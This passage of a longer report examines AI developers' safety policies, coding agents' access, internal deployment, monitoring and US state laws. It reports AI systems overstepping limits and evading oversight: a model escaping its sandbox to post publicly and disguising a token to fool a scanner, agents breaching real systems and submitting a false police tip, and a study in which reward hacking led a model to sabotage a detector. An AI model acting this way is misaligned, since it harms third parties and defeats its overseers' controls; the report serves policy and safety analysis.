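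Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even teams backed by powerful states couldn't steal and misuse its models, and that its chief executive couldn't get around the internal rules. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone because less careful companies might overtake it. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

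Anthropic slowed its AI development at the end of November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases of new advanced models. These measures differ because a company can train a model without releasing it, or release an old one while delaying a new one. In an essay, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before training. He also called for legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

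### Eighteen per cent

The most systematic criticism of such policies is the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

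Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Many companies also said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, without saying clearly who would make the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

The scores reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and mostly record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The assessment also came before Anthropic's rewrite. Version 3.4 addresses part of the criticism by defining a doubling, naming the baselines and specifying who decides. Stelling and colleagues also warned that companies that measure their risk against competitors could all weaken their standards together. That warning has become more relevant because Anthropic now makes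 its promise to delay depend on having a lead.

Applying these thresholds still requires judgment, even with more exact wording. Anthropic's threshold now contains several numbers, yet in the same week the company could defensibly say both that its newest model hadn't met the threshold and that the company itself had.

### Why Astra crossed the cybersecurity threshold first

The first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level did so in cybersecurity rather than AI research. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical for its next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, identified the model as Astra and called for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI paused part of its training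 for two weeks that month. On 1 September, it formally rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and said it would limit access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal.

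These are coding skills put to another use. In the payments service, the agent had to notice that the system couldn't distinguish a repeated request from a new one. If the same flaw affected refunds, an attacker who noticed it could send one refund request ten times and be paid ten times. Engineers and attackers look for the same mistakes in code, so a developer can hardly train a model to be very good at finding flaws to fix without also making it better at finding flaws to exploit.

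Hacking also suits current agents better than research does. An attack either works or fails, often within seconds, so an agent can try thousands of variations and learn from each. A research idea may need weeks of computing before anyone knows whether it was good, and much of the work is choosing which idea to try.

Testers can show that a model meets the cybersecurity definition by testing it on hardened systems, but OpenAI would have to watch its whole research programme for months to show a fivefold acceleration of AI research. If a model gained both abilities on the same day, the cybersecurity finding would probably come first.

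Anthropic's current policy would not have produced the same result, because its table covers chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd but accepts there is an argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough to include. Anthropic tests and restricts its models' hacking abilities outside this policy. A reader who compared only the two policies could think the companies disagree about what their models can do, when they have instead chosen to cover different risks.

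The restrictions on Astra also have little to do with most of the accidents described earlier. A filter that refuses requests to break into systems wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used a valid token to make an ordinary request.

### The same model with and without a production key

Suppose the payments company runs two copies of one model, one in a sandbox with invented customers and one that can release code to production. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds put both copies in the same class because their abilities are identical. Under these policies, neither copy needs extra safeguards if the model is below every threshold, and both do if it is above any of them.

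The row on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's policy does take access into account. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The concern is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic heads this column "capability or usage threshold", and this row depends largely on usage, so a model that was outside it could come under it without changing, because the company had come to depend on it.

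This threshold is close to the distinction between capability and permission that Factory's policy blurs, but it applies only when the potential harm is enormous. A payments agent with a production key has sensitive access but would not qualify, because nothing it could do to the payments would plausibly lead to a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply in the near term mainly to systems inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe.

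NVIDIA's framework is more relevant to ordinary customers. According to METR, the framework's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, and it considers harms in particular fields as well as catastrophes. The two copies at the payments company would differ at least in intended use, since one is meant for experiments and the other for running a live service. METR doesn't count NVIDIA among the nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, which suggests that its framework is built differently from theirs.

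A description of an agent's intended use can leave out the access that matters for risk. The PocketOS agent's purpose was a routine job in staging, so a form that recorded that purpose would have made the agent look safe.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, analyses risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Its framework has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that call for suspending development or deployment. The three factors fit the Cline compromise quite well. The environment was a build pipeline that shared a cache with a release job, the threat source was anyone who could open an issue, and the capability was running shell commands, which was the reason for using Claude. A test of the model alone would have shown only that Claude could run commands, but someone who assessed all three factors might have seen the problem.

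The laboratory developed this method for severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so applying it to a bug sorter goes beyond its original purpose. It also depends on facts that change constantly, so Cline would have had to repeat the analysis whenever a maintainer changed a workflow's settings or let the workflow share another cache.

### Why developers test the model first

A developer that has just finished training a model doesn't know what its customers will connect it to. Anthropic, for example, had no way of knowing that Crane kept a powerful token in an unrelated file. The developer can test once what the model does when given tools, whereas assessing every installation would require thousands of inspections of other companies' systems.

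Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nothing were done to prevent it. The reasoning is that a model without those abilities can't cause that harm whatever access it gets, so the developer can end the assessment there. If the model has them, the developer should assume that someone, a customer or a thief, will eventually give it the access. Some safeguards also take a long time to build. Although a company can revoke a production key in a minute, it needs more than a few weeks to protect a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service.

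This reasoning works for designing a biological weapon, which takes rare skill, but works badly for deleting a database, which took very little skill in the Replit incident.

A developer knows what its models can access inside the company, even if it doesn't know what they can access elsewhere. Anthropic decides which of its repositories, computing clusters and training jobs Claude can reach. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore covers sandboxes, pull request reviews and the monitoring of internal use, as well as the models' abilities and tendencies.

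## Coding agents inside the companies that build them

Internal deployment is an AI developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not it has released them. Coding agents there do much of their work on ordinary software, such as billing pages and chat apps, where mistakes are like those in any other company's software. But they can also edit the code that trains the next model, tests it or monitors other agents, where mistakes are harder to notice and undo.

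In the double-charge example, the shops lost money and could complain. Suppose an agent at an AI company makes a similar mistake in the program that grades a model's answers during training. The model learns from the wrong grades, but no customer is affected yet. When somebody finds the mistake, reverting the commit fixes the program, but the model has already been trained on the wrong grades.

| What the code does | What a bad change could do | Who would notice | How to undo it |
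|---|---|---|---|
| Handles payments | Charge the wrong amount | Customers and shops | Reinstall the previous version and correct the payments |
| Trains a model | Reward the wrong behaviour | Perhaps nobody until the model is finished | Fix the code and retrain |
| Tests a model | Let a dangerous model pass | Perhaps nobody until after release | Repeat the tests and withdraw the model |
| Monitors agents | Miss harmful actions or fail to record them | Perhaps nobody, because a broken monitor can look like one with nothing to report | Fix the monitor and search any other records |

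Such errors could also compound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warns that misalignment, which is now rare, could become more common and harder to understand if each model builds the next, and that people might eventually lose control. Anthropic presents this as one possibility, and also considers that the models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people haven't.

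Agents already work close to the training process. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The work required a kind of access that would also let an agent damage a training run.

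### Who writes Anthropic's code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production, while public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people.

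Counting lines gives a lot of weight to large mechanical changes. The translation of Bun added more than a million lines in one merge, which could noticeably shift a company's figure for that month. The count also doesn't distinguish code that Claude wrote under close direction from code it wrote unsupervised.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The volume is still a problem for code review, because reviewers have to read the extra code regardless of its value.

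Other companies report similar shares. Tom's Hardware quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in April that AI generated 75% of new code at Google and that engineers approved it. Pichai at least mentions human approval, but he doesn't say how carefully the engineers read the code they approve.

In September, Anthropic published a second measure, which covers research as well as code. It uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, an AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

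None of the work reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as a system that finds a problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person.

To calculate these shares, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several degrees of detail. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and that no standard method exists.

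Work records may also make Claude look more independent than it was. An engineer who spends an hour steering Claude through a task might write only that Claude finished it.

Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June article a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. He has a point about self-improvement, but an agent can weaken a safety test without improving itself if it is able to change the test and nobody reads the change properly. A rule about commit access would depend on how often agents changed training, testing or monitoring code without a person reading the change, and neither of Anthropic's percentages measures that.

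### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was giving staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong.

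One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to open a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened a pull request in the public repository.

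OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the contest. Claude read the pull request, used its idea and credited it.

In the payments company's private repository, closing a pull request would be enough to undo it. Opening one in a public repository also publishes its contents, so the action was effectively irreversible, and within weeks a competitor's model had built on OpenAI's research.

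The model made two different mistakes. Following the contest's instructions might have been confusion, since the model had received two conflicting instructions and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Getting around the sandbox is harder to excuse, because the sandbox was a fairly clear sign that the model wasn't supposed to reach GitHub, whichever instruction it was following.

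This case complicates the argument for classifying agents by access. At Replit and PocketOS, the agents had access that their users didn't know about, but a careful search could have found it. OpenAI's model wasn't supposed to have any outside access. Earlier models gave up on the pull request when they faced the same restriction, but this one kept trying until it found a way around it. An agent's real permissions can therefore depend on its capability, and a sandbox that contained one model may need retesting before the next one uses it.

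In another case, the model found that other systems had made successful but private submissions to a problem it was working on, and tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

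Scanners like this one and Factory's Droid Shield work well against an agent that includes a key by accident, but this model was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. Any system that reviews one command at a time can therefore miss the problem.

### What OpenAI changed before restoring access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these and similar incidents. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

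OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the earlier tasks. It reports, without giving a percentage, that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. The model may not have attempted the same thing in each replay, so some of the improvement could be chance.

The low-severity examples are still somewhat concerning. In one, the model tried without a good reason to log in to other OpenAI employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. These incidents did little harm partly because other limits held or the command failed. To predict what the model might do next time, it would be better to grade them by the harm they could have done.

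OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the users were too few and the period too short to rule out rare failures. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to learn partly from monitored use. But learning this way means accepting that some of the first failures will have real effects, as this one did when it reached a public website.

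### Hugging Face and the police tip

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

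This shows that agents in a test can reach real systems if somebody has configured the test badly, so internal deployment has to include evaluations as well as everyday engineering work. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about its long-running model, which concerned a different use of agents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each evaluation, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models.

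A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

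Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" in a web form for sending the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, and submitting a web form takes little ability, so a policy that adds safeguards only for the most advanced systems would not have covered this case.

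Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. The White House described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both could be fair, because Anthropic is describing the harm and the White House the conduct. Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access for models during testing.

Only OpenAI's pull request closely matches the software operations in Factory's 2025 policy. The other cases fit Factory's vaguer phrase about a system that overrides its own boundaries.

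### From a high score to a sabotaged test

These incidents are part of the evidence for a larger worry, that an agent could damage the systems meant to keep later models safe. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train agents to get high scores, but a score only approximates what the developers want. An agent may therefore learn to do things outside its task that raise the score.
2. Inside an AI company, some agents can change the code that produces the scores or checks the agents' behaviour.
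3. A harmful change can look like ordinary maintenance.
4. Reviewers have less time for each change as agents write more code.
5. A harmful change could therefore be merged, and the next model would be trained or tested under it.

There is good evidence for the first step. OpenAI's model tried to obtain other systems' solutions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how the scorer worked. The second step depends on permissions that a company can restrict by letting agents propose changes to its tests and monitors but never merge them.

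The double-charge fix illustrates the third step, even though that agent meant no harm. Its code looked reasonable and passed its tests, but it was wrong. A change that made a detector ignore one unusual kind of case could look just as reasonable, and a later reader might not be able to tell whether the agent made it by mistake or on purpose.

On the fourth step, Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is an improvement, because the company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds or so, even though nobody had tried to hide those bugs.

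The argument omits three points in developers' favour. Companies can use agents to review more code as well as to write more. Human engineers also break tests by accident, so agents should be compared with them rather than with a perfect codebase. And current models often reveal what they are doing, as OpenAI's did when it explained why it was disguising the token. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can catch a great deal while this remains true, but later models may reveal less.

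The most disputed step is the inference from cheating for a score to undermining a safety check since, by analogy, a student who copies homework doesn't usually go on to sabotage the school's plagiarism software.

### Anthropic's experiment on cheating and sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by making a test report success when the code doesn't work.

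MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on coding exercises from Anthropic's training process, chosen because the cheats worked on them. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned.

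In the sabotage test, the model worked as a coding agent in the project's own codebase and was asked to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The detectors it produced were 65% as effective as those from a comparison model.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but not as an agent. A company that tested such a model only by talking to it could conclude that it was safe and then give it commit access.

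The researchers also tried telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Cheating therefore doesn't have to lead to sabotage, and the link seems to depend partly on what the model learns about itself from cheating.

The experiment's setup made a problem easier to find. The researchers supplied the cheats, selected exercises where they worked, and asked the model to build a detector for the kind of cheating it had learned. An agent has no such obvious reason for sabotage in most coding work, so the 12% can't be used as a rate for everyday commits. The experiment also measured only attempts, so it doesn't show how many would get past an experienced reviewer. Still, it makes the idea that cheating can lead to sabotage much more plausible than it sounds.

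### The UK's supply-chain simulation

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a test involving supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install, as happened to Cline. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the task.

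Everything happened in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, so the figures don't describe what a customer's Astra would do. They may be more relevant to a developer's own tests, which often run with such filters off.

Completing an attack takes both skill and willingness. Sol might have tried more than 6.3% of the time and failed, in which case Astra was better at hacking but no more inclined to exceed its task. For a company deciding whether to give a model commit access, the completion rate, which reflects both, may be more useful than a measure of willingness alone, since an attack has to succeed to do harm.

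The result matters even though its targets were simulated. In the four Anthropic incidents, Claude had also been told during testing that it was in a simulation, but the targets were real. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

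The two experiments support different parts of the argument. In Anthropic's, a model weakened a check on its own behaviour, under unusual training. In the UK test, a model OpenAI was preparing to release went well beyond its task but didn't try to weaken its developer's safeguards. Neither experiment shows an agent successfully corrupting its successor's training, and there's no public case of that happening.

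### Who watches 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic says an online monitor checks every action the agents take before it runs, and a second system examines the records afterwards. The online monitor blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000.

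The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. Business Today reports that it flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Human monitors therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts. The engineers who assign the work presumably see some of it too, but most oversight of Anthropic's agents is clearly automated.

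That may be unavoidable at this scale, and most companies publish fewer figures. But a count of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor allowed. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode, a related safeguard, missed 17% of real cases in its March test.

Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents shows that automated oversight can miss things. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic had relied on an agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

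Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. The milder cases in the October report came to light in late September, before the outside reviewers had read anything, because preparing for the review made Anthropic check its records again.

### What METR saw but couldn't publish

Anthropic's risk reports have covered internal use since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, inside and outside the company, was "very low but not negligible". Outsiders often can't check the evidence for such conclusions.

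Anthropic's February 2026 report used a survey asking staff how much the models help as part of its evidence. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish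 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

METR disclosed that the models responsible for the recent speed-up were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Staff using the most capable one estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That estimate came from informal polls and interviews, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the February survey. METR also found that human researchers were still in control, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

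A coding model may already have written code for its successors before its public release, so a safeguard that starts at release comes too late. Outsiders who look only at released models can also misjudge the pace of AI progress. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the results from public models, and that the faster pace becomes clear only when internal models are included.

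Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations a permanent place in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. For instance, they could count the changes to monitoring code that no person had read, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

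Outside assessors' independence will depend partly on who controls what they publish. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR reached its own conclusions in the October assessment, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them.

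## Statutes and official guidance: computing power, revenue, internal use and access

METR could examine how Anthropic uses its unreleased models because Anthropic gave it access. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use. The laws identify these developers by their revenue and the computing power they used in training. Their definitions don't mention commits, builds or production access.

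The European Union also starts from computing power, but lets regulators consider a model's autonomy and tools. Singapore has published non-binding guidance that directly addresses what an agent can access and who approves its actions.

### One template in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 followed in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template, and many of their definitions match almost word for word.

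| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule, agreed with the state as appropriate |
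| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach a model much of what it needs to work as a coding agent.

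A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about a model on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and report on internal use.

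Under the revenue test, a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model, use it to write the code for the next one, and still not have to give the state a summary of the risks. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue figure and reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's earlier complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

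The computing test is harder to apply when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a firm downloads an openly available model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses a thousandth as many to train it to repair payments software. The new model is probably a frontier model, because the count includes the original training. But the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so on the most natural reading the firm is not a frontier developer. New York's law uses the same words, but Illinois's leaves them out, so the answer in Illinois is a little less clear.

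### A company's own policy, with a fine attached

The states leave large frontier developers to define their own danger thresholds. Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it defines those thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty.

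This could give legal force to specific rules about coding agents. If a developer's framework said that no agent may merge a change to training code until a person has read it, an unread merge could be a violation. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise only to "manage agents' permissions appropriately". The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their policies vague, a fault Stelling and colleagues had already criticised. New York discourages vagueness by requiring each developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of its approach.

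The laws do help with another of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, that outsiders can't tell a weakened commitment from a justified update. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can examine its reasons, even if they are unconvincing.

Illinois adds an audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without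 taking copies.

The auditor's report covers compliance and internal controls, but the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the thresholds are adequate. A developer with a lax framework and excellent records could pass, and the public would see a redacted copy of the report. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR went further and judged whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions, but Anthropic agreed to those reviews voluntarily.

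A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The bigger deterrent is probably the publicity, or the risk that a false statement to a state agency would come up in another lawsuit.

Factory's policy gets none of this legal force as long as Factory doesn't train a frontier model.

### Internal use and the third meaning of "deploy"

Factory used "deployment" both for an agent releasing code and for Factory releasing an agent. Under the state laws, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party. An agent that puts a payments fix into production isn't deploying a frontier model in this sense, and neither is an AI company that gives 30,000 copies of an unreleased model access to the company's own repositories.

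The public transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so it wouldn't have covered the unreleased models that METR found were speeding up Anthropic's research. Two other duties would have covered them. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

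These provisions come closest to covering an agent's permissions. To assess internal use properly, a developer would have to find out which agents can change its training code, tests and monitors. But the laws don't require such a list, and a summary of "any assessment" can only be as informative as the assessment itself. The laws also don't define "extensively", although using tens of thousands of agents would surely qualify.

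The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, or the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests. The exemption may encourage developers to be frank, and it protects details that would help a thief, but it also prevents anyone outside the agency from judging how carefully a summary was prepared.

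Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, one of which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised an access token so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it, seems to fit the first part of this description. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that hiding a token in a research task didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. Incident reports are confidential, so the public wouldn't know if a developer had decided otherwise and reported such an incident.

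In Illinois, companies must apparently start summarising their internal-use assessments and publishing transparency reports in January 2027, because these duties have no separate start date. The framework that should guide those assessments isn't compulsory until January 2028. This gap probably makes little practical difference, because most companies large enough to be covered will already have a framework for California.

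### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three states define in the same way. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
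- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The accidents at Replit and PocketOS were far too small to count, but a much larger accident might not count either. Suppose the payments agent mistakes a database for a test copy and deletes it, causing $2 billion in losses. It hasn't helped anyone make a weapon, an accidental deletion is hardly a cyberattack, and theft normally requires an intention to take something. The only remaining category is evading control. If the engineer had told the agent to stay in staging, a lawyer could argue that it evaded her control by reaching production. The argument is much weaker if she had given it a token with too much access, because the agent was using the permissions it had.

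A very large accident caused by giving a coding agent too much access might therefore fall outside the definition. Legislators were probably thinking of models that attack or escape, and the companies' thresholds focus on similar dangers.

The phrase about human oversight resembles Factory's "without human intervention", but in the statutes it separates an AI's attack from a person's, since someone who knowingly supervises a cyberattack can be prosecuted for it. The definitions leave unclear whether an automated review or an unread approval would count as "meaningful" oversight, so that word could matter a great deal.

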